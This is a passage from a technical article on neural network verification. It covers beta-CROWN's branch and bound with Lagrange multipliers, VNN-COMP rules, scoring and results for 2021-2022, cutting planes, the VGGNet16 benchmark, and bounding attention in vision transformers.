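- If $x_1 + x_2$ is 0 or more, the first ReLU outputs $x_1 + x_2$. The bound becomes $2 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$, which drops to 0 at the corner (1, 1). The verifier has to split this case on $x_1 - x_2$.
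  - If $x_1 - x_2$ is 0 or more, $f = 3 - 2x_1$, which is at least 1.
  - If $x_1 - x_2$ is negative, $f = 3 - x_1 - x_2$, which is also at least 1.

All three final cases are above 0.5, so the property holds. The full table in the first section had four cases, but the verifier needed only three because it did not have to split the second ReLU when the first was inactive. The saving is small here, but in a network with $n$ unstable neurons, settling a case after $k$ splits covers up to $2^{n-k}$ rows of the full table at once. This is how a verifier can finish when checking every row is infeasible.

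The verifier also looks for counterexamples during the search. It runs the real network on an input where the linear bound is lowest, since that input is a plausible counterexample. For the first bound on $f$, one such input is (1, 1), where the true value is 1. If that value had been below 0.5, the verifier would have stopped and returned "violated".

How many cases the verifier needs depends on which neuron it splits first. A common rule called BaBSR estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. A later rule, filtered smart branching, computes the bounds for the few neurons with the highest estimates, then uses those bounds to choose one.

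### Beta: making the bound respect the split

For the case $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, the calculation above treated the first ReLU as active but minimized over the whole box, including points where $x_1 + x_2$ is negative. This didn't affect the result because the minimum is at the corner (1, 1), which belongs to the case. Usually, including those points makes the lower bound looser.

For the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, plain CROWN gives a lower bound of −1 in the case $x \ge 0$, although the true minimum is 0. The ReLU is active in this case, so it outputs $x$, but plain CROWN cannot enforce $x \ge 0$ and still minimizes over the whole range, including $x = -1$. The split makes the bound worse here, because without it a lower line of slope 0 would have given the correct bound of 0.

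Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for folding a constraint into the function that one wants to minimise. For a split $z \ge 0$, subtract $\beta z$ from the bound, where $\beta$ is any number that is 0 or larger. At every point that satisfies the constraint, this subtracts something that is 0 or positive, so it can only lower the function there. A lower bound on the new function over the whole range is therefore also a lower bound on the original function over the case. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$,

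$$\min_{-1 \le x \le 1} (x - \beta x) = -|1 - \beta|.$$

With $\beta = 0$ the bound is −1, as before. It rises to −0.5 at $\beta = 0.5$ and to 0 at $\beta = 1$, where it is exact. At $\beta = 2$ the bound falls back to −1, which is still sound but no tighter than at $\beta = 0$. For a split $z < 0$ the verifier adds $\beta z$ instead.

In the backward pass, this adds one term per ReLU layer to the coefficients, just after they pass through that layer. Wang and colleagues tune the betas by gradient ascent, as they do the slopes. Any $\beta \geq 0$ gives a valid bound, so this tuning can also stop early.

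The multipliers also repair a defect that Xu and colleagues had pointed out in their own method: splitting every ReLU might still leave the question open. The network $g$ above shows how. With both ReLUs split there is nothing more to split, and these are the bounds for the four cases:

| $x$ | $x - 0.5$ | $g$ in this case | Bound without beta | Bound with beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 0 or more | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
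| 0 or more | negative | $0.1 + x$ | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| negative | 0 or more | $0.6 - x$ | −0.4 | rises without limit |
| negative | negative | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The third case is impossible, since no number is both below 0 and at least 0.5. Plain CROWN doesn't notice, and computes a bound of −0.4 for an empty set. With two multipliers, $\beta_1$ for the first split and $\beta_2$ for the second, the function becomes

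$$0.6 - x + \beta_1 x - \beta_2 (x - 0.5).$$

Setting $\beta_1 = 1 + \beta_2$ cancels every $x$ term and leaves a lower bound of $0.6 + 0.5\beta_2$, which grows without limit as $\beta_2$ increases. A lower bound that exceeds a value the network actually takes is a sign that the case is empty, so the verifier drops it.

*Fast and Complete* had handled such leftover cases by switching to a linear programming solver once 12,000 cases were open. Wang and colleagues proved that with the multipliers, branch and bound on ReLUs is sound and complete without such a solver. They also proved that if $l$ and $u$ stay fixed, the best alphas and betas give exactly the bound of a linear program that includes the split constraints. They report that the verifier usually finishes or runs out of time long before it has split every unstable neuron, so in practice the multipliers help mainly by closing cases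 sooner.

### Thousands of cases at once

Each step in solving a linear program depends on the one before, so a GPU does little to speed it up. A backward pass consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, which GPUs are built for. The cases in a branch and bound search also share the same network and differ only in which ReLUs they fix and in the values of the alphas and betas, so the verifier can run the pass on many cases at once. Wang and colleagues did this with up to 4,096 cases in a batch, giving each batch 20 rounds of tuning, on one gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. When only one case is open, a batch of that size lets the verifier split it twelve levels deep at once.

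On Base, a small CIFAR-10 classifier with about 106,000 parameters, the LP-based BaBSR verifier examined an average of about 1,020 cases per property in 2,368 seconds, or one every 2.3 seconds. Beta-CROWN with filtered smart branching examined 208,000 cases in 118 seconds, or about 1,760 per second. It examined about 200 times as many cases but processed each about 4,000 times as fast, so it was about 20 times as fast overall.

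Wang and colleagues tested the method on Base and two related networks, one wider and one deeper, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. The table gives the average time in seconds, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, linear programs | 2,368 (36%) | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) |
| ERAN | 806 (5%) | 632 (9%) | 546 (0%) |
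| OVAL | 662 (16%) | 280 (6%) | 95 (1%) |
| Alpha-CROWN with BaBSR's rule | 695 (17%) | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) |
| Beta-CROWN with BaBSR's rule | 226 (6%) | 118 (3%) | 6.1 (0%) |
| Beta-CROWN with filtered smart branching | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |

Like the comparisons of earlier years, this one uses times measured on different machines. Wang and colleagues copied the times for ERAN and OVAL from the report on the 2020 competition, in which each team used its own machine. They took the times for the other rival methods from the papers that introduced them. A twofold difference in this table may therefore be due to hardware, but the more than 480-fold difference between the first and last rows on Deep can hardly be.

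The case counts don't depend on the hardware, and they show what the multipliers contributed. On Deep, with the same branching rule, alpha-CROWN needed 2,455 cases on average and beta-CROWN needed 205. Better branching cut this to 41. On Base, the count rose from about 120,000 with alpha-CROWN to 510,000 with beta-CROWN, while timeouts fell from 17% to 6%. Faster processing let the search get much further on the hard properties within the one-hour limit.

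Xu and colleagues had reported smaller gains the year before in the alpha-CROWN paper, with speedups of about 10, 4 and 20 times on the three networks. They compared their verifier with the best one that used linear programs, which chose its splits with a trained graph neural network.

### How tight the bounds were

A branch and bound search that stops early still gives a valid lower bound, the lowest among its open cases. Wang and colleagues used this to compare beta-CROWN with incomplete verifiers, which never split and instead rely on better relaxations. They measured verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. An attack gives an upper limit on verified accuracy, because no one can prove an image robust if the attack succeeds on it.

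| Network | CROWN | PRIMA | Beta-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8% | 59.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| MNIST, five layers of 100 | 16.0% | 51.0% | 69.9% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1% | 48.3% | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, trained on attacks | 21.5% | 38.0% | 46.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

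PRIMA was the strongest of the rivals that relax several ReLUs jointly, which gives tighter bounds than relaxing each one separately. Beta-CROWN relaxes them separately but compensated by splitting, and it decided nearly every image on the small convolutional network.

The two large CIFAR-10 networks in the third and fourth rows have over two million parameters each, but the gap to the upper limit is 3.4 percentage points for one and 18.5 for the other. The network with the 18.5-point gap had undergone adversarial training, which helps a network withstand attacks but does not make proofs easier. Some of that gap could also come from the attack, which may have missed some failures. For the fully connected MNIST networks, the verifier also relied on mixed integer programs, using 80% of its time budget to compute ranges with them. Wang and colleagues said this approach does not scale beyond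 such small networks.

They also compared their method with semidefinite programming, a relaxation that is usually tighter than one using straight lines but takes far more computation. The GPU implementation they looked at, SDP-FO, needed two to three hours for each property. Checking 200 images against ten classes would have taken 5,400 GPU hours, so they quoted its published results. Beta-CROWN verified more images on all seven networks in that comparison. In a separate test of 100 images on each of two networks, it also produced the tighter bound every time, taking 3 minutes per image compared with 178 for SDP-FO.

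Much of the verifier's advantage over exact solvers came from processing many cases together, but fewer cases fit in the graphics card's memory as networks grow. It could process 1,024 to 4,096 cases at a time for the small convolutional networks, but only 10 for the large convolutional CIFAR-10 network and 8 for the residual network. Recomputing the ranges of all neurons for every case was also too slow, so the verifier computed them once at the start and afterwards updated only the neurons it had split. This made the bounds looser but let the search cover more cases, which worked better on most of the networks. Wang and colleagues wrote that all verifiers based on branch and bound, including theirs, were limited to fairly small models, "far from the ImageNet scale".

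### The people behind it

Researchers from several institutions built alpha-beta-CROWN. Huan Zhang, then at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), worked on CROWN during an internship at IBM Research and shared first authorship of the paper with Tsui-Wei Weng of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kaidi Xu of Northeastern University shared first authorship of the 2020 papers on auto_LiRPA and alpha-CROWN with Zhang, and Zhouxing Shi of Tsinghua University was also a first author on auto_LiRPA. Shiqi Wang of Columbia University, a co-author of the alpha-CROWN paper, led the beta-CROWN paper jointly with Zhang and Xu. Only Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, a professor at UCLA, are on all four papers.

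By the time of the beta-CROWN paper, Zhang had moved to Carnegie Mellon University, and he later joined the faculty of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC). The project's leadership appears to have moved with him. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues list a team of nine, all at UIUC, with Xiangru Zhong as student lead and Zhang as faculty advisor. UCLA, Drexel, Duke and RWTH Aachen are still among the organisations behind the tool. The 2026 verifier keeps the four components described here and adds cutting planes (extra constraints that tighten the bounds) and branching on nonlinear functions other than ReLU. On smaller networks it also uses the mixed integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, with ranges that alpha-CROWN supplies.

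## 2021 and 2022: common rules, the first wins and a network of 138 million parameters

When the organisers took over running the programs in 2021, every program had to read the same files, run on comparable hardware and work within the same time limits.

### One format for networks and one for properties

The networks came as ONNX files. ONNX, short for Open Neural Network Exchange, stores a network as a graph of standard operations together with its weights. The properties came as VNN-LIB files, which use a small part of SMT-LIB, a language for logic solvers. A VNN-LIB file declares one variable for each input and output of the network and then describes a counterexample. For the two-input network of the earlier sections, the property that $f$ is always above 0 looks like this:

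```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
```

The four lines after the declarations define the input box, and the last line defines the failure, an output of 0 or less. If no point meets all five conditions, the property holds. In a robustness property for a classifier with ten classes, the last line becomes nine alternatives joined by "or", each stating that one wrong class scores at least as high as the right one.

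The VNN-LIB 1.0 format was simple to read but had no formal grammar. Ladner and colleagues report that each team wrote its own parser and that the parsers accepted slightly different files. The format also could not express a property about two networks, or about two runs of the same network. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can express both.

### Machines, time limits and startup time

In 2021 each team chose between two machines from Amazon's cloud service, one with many processor cores and one with a graphics card. Both cost about three dollars an hour. Several teams told the organisers that their programs needed a strong processor and a strong graphics card together, and in 2022 the choice was wider. Brix and colleagues list the options:

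| Machine | Processor cores (virtual) | Memory | Graphics card | Offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r5.12xlarge | 48 | 384 GB | none | 2021 |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 2021, 2022 |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | 2022 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 2022 |
| t2.large | 2 | 8 GB | none | 2022 |

The last machine is much weaker and cheaper than the others. The organisers installed the 2021 entries by hand, often after some discussion with the teams. In 2022 a website installed entries automatically, so teams could test their programs on the competition's machines as often as they liked.

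Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance, and the limits within one benchmark may total at most six hours. That allows six one-hour instances or a hundred of 3.6 minutes. The verifier restarts for every instance, which puts programs that are slow to load libraries and initialise a graphics card at a disadvantage. The organisers therefore measured startup time on trivial networks and subtracted it. In 2021 it ranged from 0.2 seconds for Marabou to 52.2 seconds for Stanford's RPM; alpha-beta-CROWN took 6.1 seconds.

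The teams also supplied most of the problems. Each team could propose one benchmark in 2021 and two in 2022. Companies could also propose one in 2022 without entering a program. That year, proposers had to include a script that generated new random instances, so that nobody could tune a program to the exact test set. Teams could still tune their programs to a benchmark as a whole.

### How the scoring works

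A program collects points on each instance, and the points have changed over the years:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "holds" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Correct "violated" | 10, or 1 if a simple attack also succeeds | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong answer | −100 | −100 | −150 |
| Fastest / second fastest | +2 / +1 | +2 / +1 | none |

A timeout or an "unknown" scores zero, so guessing raises a program's score only if the guesses are right more than ten times as often as they are wrong (fifteen times in 2026). For the speed bonus, the organisers counted all times under one second as one second and ignored differences of up to 0.2 seconds, so several programs could receive it.

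If $P_{t,b}$ is the number of points that program $t$ collects on benchmark $b$, its total score is

$$\sum_b 100 \cdot \frac{P_{t,b}}{\max_u P_{u,b}},$$

where $u$ runs over all the programs and a negative result on a benchmark counts as 0. The best program on each benchmark therefore gets exactly 100.

In the 2022 VGGNet16 benchmark, for example, alpha-beta-CROWN earned 150 points for settling 15 instances. It was fastest on 11 of them and second on four, which added 26 points for a total of 176. The runner-up, nnenum from Stony Brook University, settled 12 and came second on seven, for 127 points. Its benchmark score was therefore 72.2, which is 127 as a percentage of 176.

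This formula gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its number of instances. In the final ranking, settling one more VGGNet16 instance added about 6 points, while settling one more instance of the reinforcement learning benchmark, where the top program settled 296, added about a third of a point. Scores are also relative to the best entry of that year, so a score of 100 does not mean that the benchmark is solved. In 2021 the OVAL verifier, from Oxford, scored 100 on its own team's benchmark by settling 14 of 30 instances. Scores from different years therefore can't be compared to measure progress, and counts of settled instances are better for this.

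### The 2021 results

Twelve teams entered. Alpha-beta-CROWN won with 779.7 of a possible 800 points, about 75 more than VeriNet's 705.0. Bak and colleagues also published a ranking with a cruder correction for startup time, in which the scores were 779.2 and 701.2, a margin of 78 points.

| Verifier | Developers | Score | "Holds" | "Violated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia, UCLA | 779.7 | 589 | 177 |
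| VeriNet | Imperial College London | 705.0 | 542 | 175 |
| ERAN | ETH Zurich, UIUC | 643.4 | 479 | 177 |
| OVAL | Oxford | 581.8 | 461 | 175 |
| Marabou | Hebrew University, Stanford and others | 339.0 | 261 | 103 |

The last two columns include the unscored CIFAR-10 problems left over from 2020. ERAN and OVAL shared third place because OVAL led by 582.0 to 581.1 under the cruder correction. The ranking also depended on which program was treated as correct when two disagreed. The 2021 rules did not require programs to provide their counterexamples, so the organisers could only take a vote or discount the result that differed from the others.

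The remaining seven programs scored between 24.3 (DNNF) and 201.9 (Debona). The organisers' baseline, which tried random inputs, scored 1.9. Programs often scored low because they could read few of the benchmarks. Nnenum was the best program on ACAS Xu but came eighth overall because it entered only three of the eight scored benchmarks.

Alpha-beta-CROWN had the top score on six of the eight benchmarks. The top four programs found almost the same number of counterexamples but differed in the number of proofs. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed a new benchmark consisting of two residual networks with 6,244 and 14,436 ReLUs. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 58 of the benchmark's 72 instances, and VeriNet proved 48. Plain CROWN, with no tuning or splitting, could certify only 23.28% of test images on the larger network at the benchmark's $\epsilon$.

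The largest network of 2021 had about 42 million parameters, but most of its weights were zero. It was a database index, which takes a single input, a key, and predicts where the record is stored. ONNX had no direct way to store a matrix of mostly zeros, so the network's files included the zeros and shrank by a factor of more than a hundred when zipped.

### Cutting planes

For the 2022 competition, the alpha-beta-CROWN team added GCP-CROWN, a method that Huan Zhang, Shiqi Wang, Kaidi Xu and others published that year. GCP stands for general cutting planes. Even with the best slopes, the straight lines enclose each ReLU separately and ignore what the other ReLUs can do at the same time. GCP-CROWN addresses this weakness.

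The two-input network has ReLU outputs $r_1$ and $r_2$, with $f = 3 - r_1 - r_2$. At the input (1, 0), both ReLUs receive 1 and output 1. The upper lines allow each output to reach 1.5, which gives $f = 0$, so CROWN's bound on $f$ is 0 although the true minimum is 1.

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies and some of the spurious ones do not. One that works here is

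$$r_1 + r_2 \le 1 + x_1.$$

The cut holds in all four cases of active and inactive neurons. The sum $r_1 + r_2$ equals 0, $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ or $2x_1$, and none of these can exceed $1 + x_1$ because both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The upper lines alone give only $r_1 + r_2 \le 2 + x_1$, so the cut is tighter by 1 everywhere. It excludes the false point above, where the sum is 3 and the cut allows at most 2.

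The verifier can use the cut in the way that beta-CROWN uses a split. It multiplies the inequality by a number $\gamma \ge 0$ and adds it to the function it wants to bound:

$$f + \gamma\,(r_1 + r_2 - 1 - x_1).$$

The bracket is never positive for the real network, so a lower bound on the new function also holds for $f$. With $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, both ReLUs still have negative weights and get their upper lines, and the backward pass gives

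$$f \ge 1 + \gamma - x_1,$$

whose minimum over the box is $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$ this is CROWN's old bound of 0, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is exactly 1. A value of 0.5 is enough to prove the property $f \ge 0.5$ without any splitting, whereas the branch and bound search in the previous section needed three cases.

Checking every case to find a cut is possible with two neurons but impractical with thousands. Alpha-beta-CROWN gets its cuts from a mixed integer solver, which routinely derives such inequalities from the encoding with 0/1 variables. Bound propagation then runs on the graphics card as before, with one more multiplier to tune for each cut. MN-BaB from ETH Zurich, which came second in 2022, served the same purpose by relaxing small groups of ReLUs jointly.

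The cuts probably account for part of alpha-beta-CROWN's improvement on OVAL's benchmark of three small CIFAR-10 networks, for which its 2022 entry required a licence for CPLEX, IBM's solver. It settled 14 of 30 instances in 2021 and 26 in 2022, with the same networks and the same 720-second limit. But the organisers had drawn new images, and VeriNet, which did not use cuts, made a smaller gain, from 13 to 18, after moving from a processor-only machine to one with a graphics card. The benchmark's networks have at most 6,756 ReLUs, a size that a mixed integer solver can still work on.

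### The 2022 results

Eleven teams entered in 2022. The scored benchmarks yielded 13 separate scores, for a maximum total of 1,300 points. The results are in Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*.

| Verifier | Score | "Holds" | "Violated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1274.9 | 723 | 227 |
| MN-BaB | 1017.5 | 585 | 227 |
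| VeriNet | 892.4 | 526 | 228 |
| nnenum | 534.0 | 319 | 196 |
| CGDTest | 408.4 | 304 | 101 |
| PeregriNN | 399.0 | 287 | 191 |
| Marabou | 372.2 | 302 | 148 |

Debona, FastBATLLNN, VeraPak and AveriNN followed. FastBATLLNN, which handles only two-level lattice networks, entered only the benchmark for them, won it, and came ninth overall with 100 points. CGDTest, in fifth place, only searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, so its "holds" answers are not proofs. 41 of its answers were wrong.

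In 2022, alpha-beta-CROWN won by 257 points, a larger margin than the year before. Its lead again came entirely from proofs, and VeriNet found one more counterexample than it did. The top three tools all combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics card. Alpha-beta-CROWN lost about 15 points on one instance from an aircraft maintenance benchmark, where it correctly answered "violated" but did not save the counterexample to disk. The 2022 rules counted that as a wrong answer.

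Almost half of alpha-beta-CROWN's margin over MN-BaB came from two benchmarks, VGGNet16 and Carvana. The Carvana networks mark which pixels of a photograph belong to a car, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 39 of 72 instances there, against 19 for MN-BaB and 3 for VeriNet. On the reinforcement learning benchmark, whose networks have at most 512 neurons and eight inputs, six programs scored above 98, so the results did not show which was ahead.

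The alpha-beta-CROWN team had also proposed a set of larger residual networks, with 5.4 to 31.6 million parameters and 55,000 to 287,000 ReLUs. The set is a fair test of proofs at this size because the team removed every image for which a 100-step attack with 20 random restarts found a counterexample, and every image that plain CROWN could already prove robust. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 69 of the remaining 98. MN-BaB and VeriNet found counterexamples for three images that the attack had missed.

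The team trained those networks with a mix of certified training and training on attacks, giving certified training 95 to 99% of the weight. Müller and colleagues reprint the team's explanation that training on attacks alone produced networks nobody could verify, while certified training alone produced inaccurate networks that were too easy to verify. The resulting classifiers were right on 51.61 to 54.57% of ordinary CIFAR-100 images and 35.04% of those from Tiny ImageNet. A network with 31.6 million parameters was therefore verifiable partly because of how it had been trained.

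### VGGNet16

The largest network in the 2022 competition was VGGNet-16, with 138,356,520 parameters. It is a well-known design for classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large dataset with 1,000 categories. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Stanley Bak, an organiser of the competition and the developer of nnenum, proposed the benchmark to scale up the networks under analysis.

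The benchmark's 18 instances all use this network. Each starts from an image from a different category and a random selection of pixels that can change. In the smallest case, only one pixel can change. In the largest, Müller and colleagues report "over 95k" input values, or roughly 63% of the image. They add that the benchmark did not let the whole image vary because this caused a problem with the public parser for VNN-LIB files. The 2026 overview of benchmarks instead gives a figure of about 150,000, which would be the entire image. The 2022 account is more specific and comes from the year Bak made the instances, but it gives neither the size of the permitted changes nor the number of instances of each kind.

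About 103 million of the 138 million parameters are in a single matrix, which connects the 25,088 outputs of the convolutional part to a layer of 4,096 neurons, so these parameters can contribute at most 4,096 unstable neurons. The whole network has 13.6 million neurons, and the property being verified determines how many of them can vary. The first layer slides 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels over the image and has about 3.2 million neurons. Changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of them, because each filter covers that pixel in at most nine positions. The effect spreads in later layers, but those have fewer neurons. If 95,000 input values may change, the changes can reach nearly every neuron in the first layer.

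Müller and colleagues list the running time of every program on every instance. Sorted by how long alpha-beta-CROWN needed, they look like this:

| Time of alpha-beta-CROWN | Instances | Answer | Who else settled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 seconds | 7 | 6 hold, 1 violated | nnenum all 7; MN-BaB and VeriNet 6 each |
| 14 to 19 seconds | 3 | hold | nnenum |
| 54 to 164 seconds | 3 | hold | nnenum, 2 of them |
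| 857 and 1,003 seconds | 2 | hold | nobody |
| not settled | 3 | 1 violated, 2 open | CGDTest, 1 of them |

The seven quick instances took almost the same time, so the verifier probably settled them with its first bounds or its first attack and hardly had to split. Beyond these seven, the time rises steeply to almost 17 minutes. The choice of method mattered a good deal even on the easy instances. Alpha-beta-CROWN took 7.8 seconds on one of them, while nnenum took 46, MN-BaB 353 and VeriNet 742. Nnenum came second here on a machine without a graphics card. It could analyse the network only because Bak had extended it for this competition to convert max pooling, an operation that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, into ReLU layers.

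On the last line, CGDTest, which searches for counterexamples but cannot prove properties, found one after 642 seconds where the verifiers had found nothing. On four other instances of the same benchmark, it wrongly reported "holds" or "violated", which left it with −378 points and a score of 0.

In 2022, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 14 properties of VGGNet-16. Each property is that, for one photograph and one random selection of its pixels, no change to those pixels within the permitted range makes the network assign the image to another class. If the verifier and its rounded arithmetic are sound, each proof covers all of the infinitely many images that such changes can produce. The proofs do not cover larger changes, changes to other pixels in the same photograph, or other photographs in ImageNet. They also do not measure the network's robust accuracy, because the 18 instances are not a representative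 sample of the test set.

Computing bounds for a network of this size is difficult when most of the image may vary. If a verifier ran CROWN's backward pass for all 4,096 neurons of the first fully connected layer together, then at the first convolutional layer it would need 3.2 million coefficients, one per neuron in that layer, for each of the 4,096. Those 13 billion coefficients would take up about 53 gigabytes, and the largest graphics card available had 24. The verifier can instead process the neurons in batches, which takes longer, or use looser bounds for some layers, which loses precision. For this reason, Brix and colleagues, writing after the 2022 edition, listed VGGNet16 with dense input changes among the field's remaining challenges. The benchmark was still part of the competition in 2026, under its 2022 name.

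## 2023 and 2024: transformers, other nonlinear functions and tighter bounds

VGGNet-16 is large, but its nonlinear steps, ReLUs and max pooling, consist of linear pieces, so a verifier that splits often enough ends up with linear functions. This doesn't work for transformers, which also contain curved functions. In 2023 the alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of two small vision transformers and extended its verifier to split on curved functions.

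### Why attention is harder to bound than ReLU

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers exchange information between patches through an operation called attention. For each patch $i$, the network multiplies the patch's numbers by three matrices of weights to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The new content of patch $i$ is then

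$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries. The formula for $w_{ij}$ is the softmax, which turns the scores $s_{ij}$ into positive weights that add up to 1. A layer with three heads does all this three times in parallel, with different matrices.

Attention multiplies variables by each other, whereas the layers of a ReLU network multiply them only by fixed weights. It multiplies queries by keys and then softmax weights by values, all of which depend on the input image. A transformer would therefore remain nonlinear even if a verifier fixed the state of every ReLU in it.

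The softmax introduces exponentials and a division. With two patches whose scores both lie between −1 and 1, each exponential is between 0.37 and 2.72, and their sum is between 0.74 and 5.44. Interval arithmetic divides the largest numerator by the smallest denominator, which gives an upper bound of 3.7 on each weight. The true maximum is 0.88, because the numerator is also a term in the denominator. Exponentials also magnify any looseness in the score bounds. If a score's bounds widen to −3 and 3, its exponential ranges from 0.05 to 20.

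### Linear bounds for a product

To carry linear bounds through attention, a verifier needs linear functions that enclose a product $xy$. Let $x$ lie between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$. Then $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$ can't be negative, and neither can $(u_x - x)(u_y - y)$. Multiplying these out gives two lower bounds:

$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, \qquad xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y.$$

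The products $(x - l_x)(u_y - y)$ and $(u_x - x)(y - l_y)$ give two upper bounds in the same way:

$$xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, \qquad xy \le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y.$$

A weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a lower bound, and the same holds for the upper bounds. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses this to make the bounds adjustable. It tunes the weight in each average, a number between 0 and 1, by gradient ascent, as alpha-CROWN does with the slopes of its lower bounds on ReLUs.

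A small function with the same trait as attention, in that both factors depend on the same input, is

$$t(x) = x\,(x+1), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

Its true minimum is −0.25, at $x = -0.5$. The second factor lies between 0 and 2, so the two lower bounds are $-x-1$ and $3x-1$, whose minimums are −2 and −4. The best weighted average puts three quarters of the weight on $-x-1$ and one quarter on $3x-1$, so the $x$ terms cancel and the bound is −1.

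To prove that $t$ stays above −0.3, the verifier has to split the range of $x$ and recompute the range of $x+1$ on each side. Splitting in the middle, at 0, proves the property on the right half, where the bound is 0. On the left half the best bound is −0.5, which is too low, so that half needs another split, for three cases in total. Splitting at −0.5 instead gives a bound of −0.25 on both sides, so two cases are enough.

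The only sensible place to split a ReLU is at 0, and one split there removes the error. For a product $xy$, however, the gap between $xy$ and its first lower bound is $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$, so halving the range of $x$ or $y$ halves the largest gap but never closes it.

### GenBaB: where to split a curve

GenBaB (general branch and bound), the method of Shi and colleagues, splits the range of any neuron that feeds a nonlinear function, at a point it chooses, and enforces the split with multipliers as beta-CROWN does. A neuron in a transformer can feed several such functions, and one split tightens the bounds on all of them.

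Searching for the best splitting point during verification would be slow, so GenBaB computes the points beforehand. For each kind of nonlinear function in the network, it goes through possible ranges between −5 and 5 and stores in a table the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. This took 49 seconds for networks with sigmoid functions and about 12 minutes for vision transformers, and is needed only once per network. GenBaB computes the table without considering the rest of the network. For a single product, the area is smallest when the split is in the middle, so the table would contain the midpoint instead of the better point in the example above. The table helps more with functions that bend unevenly, such as the exponential.

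GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to split. During the first backward pass, the verifier saves linear bounds for each neuron in terms of the network's inputs. To estimate the gain from a split, GenBaB recomputes the bounds only for the functions directly after the neuron and uses the saved bounds for the rest of the way back to the inputs. The older BaBSR rule stops before the inputs and drops the unresolved terms. On a network with four layers of 100 sine functions, a version of BaBSR adapted to curves, with splits in the middle, verified 9 of 100 properties. The new rule raised this to 56, and adding the table of splitting points raised it to 60.

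The results below are for CIFAR-10 images with $\epsilon = 1/255$ and a 300-second time limit. Shi and colleagues removed the images that plain CROWN could prove robust and those on which an attack succeeded, so the second column gives the number of properties that might be provable. The ViT rows are vision transformers.

| Network | Possible | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
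| ViT, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| ViT, 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| ViT, 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| ViT, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 4 | no ReLUs | 60 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 500 | 100 | 4 | no ReLUs | 22 |
| GeLU, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 44 | no ReLUs | 82 |
| GeLU, 4 layers of 500 | 100 | 27 | no ReLUs | 39 |

Splitting helped greatly on the transformers, but nearly all of the improvement came from splitting their ReLUs. Also splitting the products, exponentials and divisions added only one or two verified properties per network. Splitting functions other than ReLU matters more for networks without ReLUs, but there the gains shrink quickly as the networks get wider, and the widest has only 2,000 hidden neurons.

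GenBaB also made it possible to verify a benchmark on electric power grids, in which a network proposes how to run the power plants. Checking the proposal against the physics of the grid involves sines, squares and products. Shi and colleagues verified 22 of the benchmark's 23 properties, and an attack refuted the other. Without splitting, the verifier proved 16.

### The vision transformer benchmark

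The alpha-beta-CROWN team built its 2023 benchmark on this work. According to the team's description, reprinted in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark has two networks with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The team deliberately made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so difficult to verify.

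| | Two-layer network | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 59.78% | 62.21% |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Size of a patch in pixels | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
| Heads in each layer | 3 | 3 |
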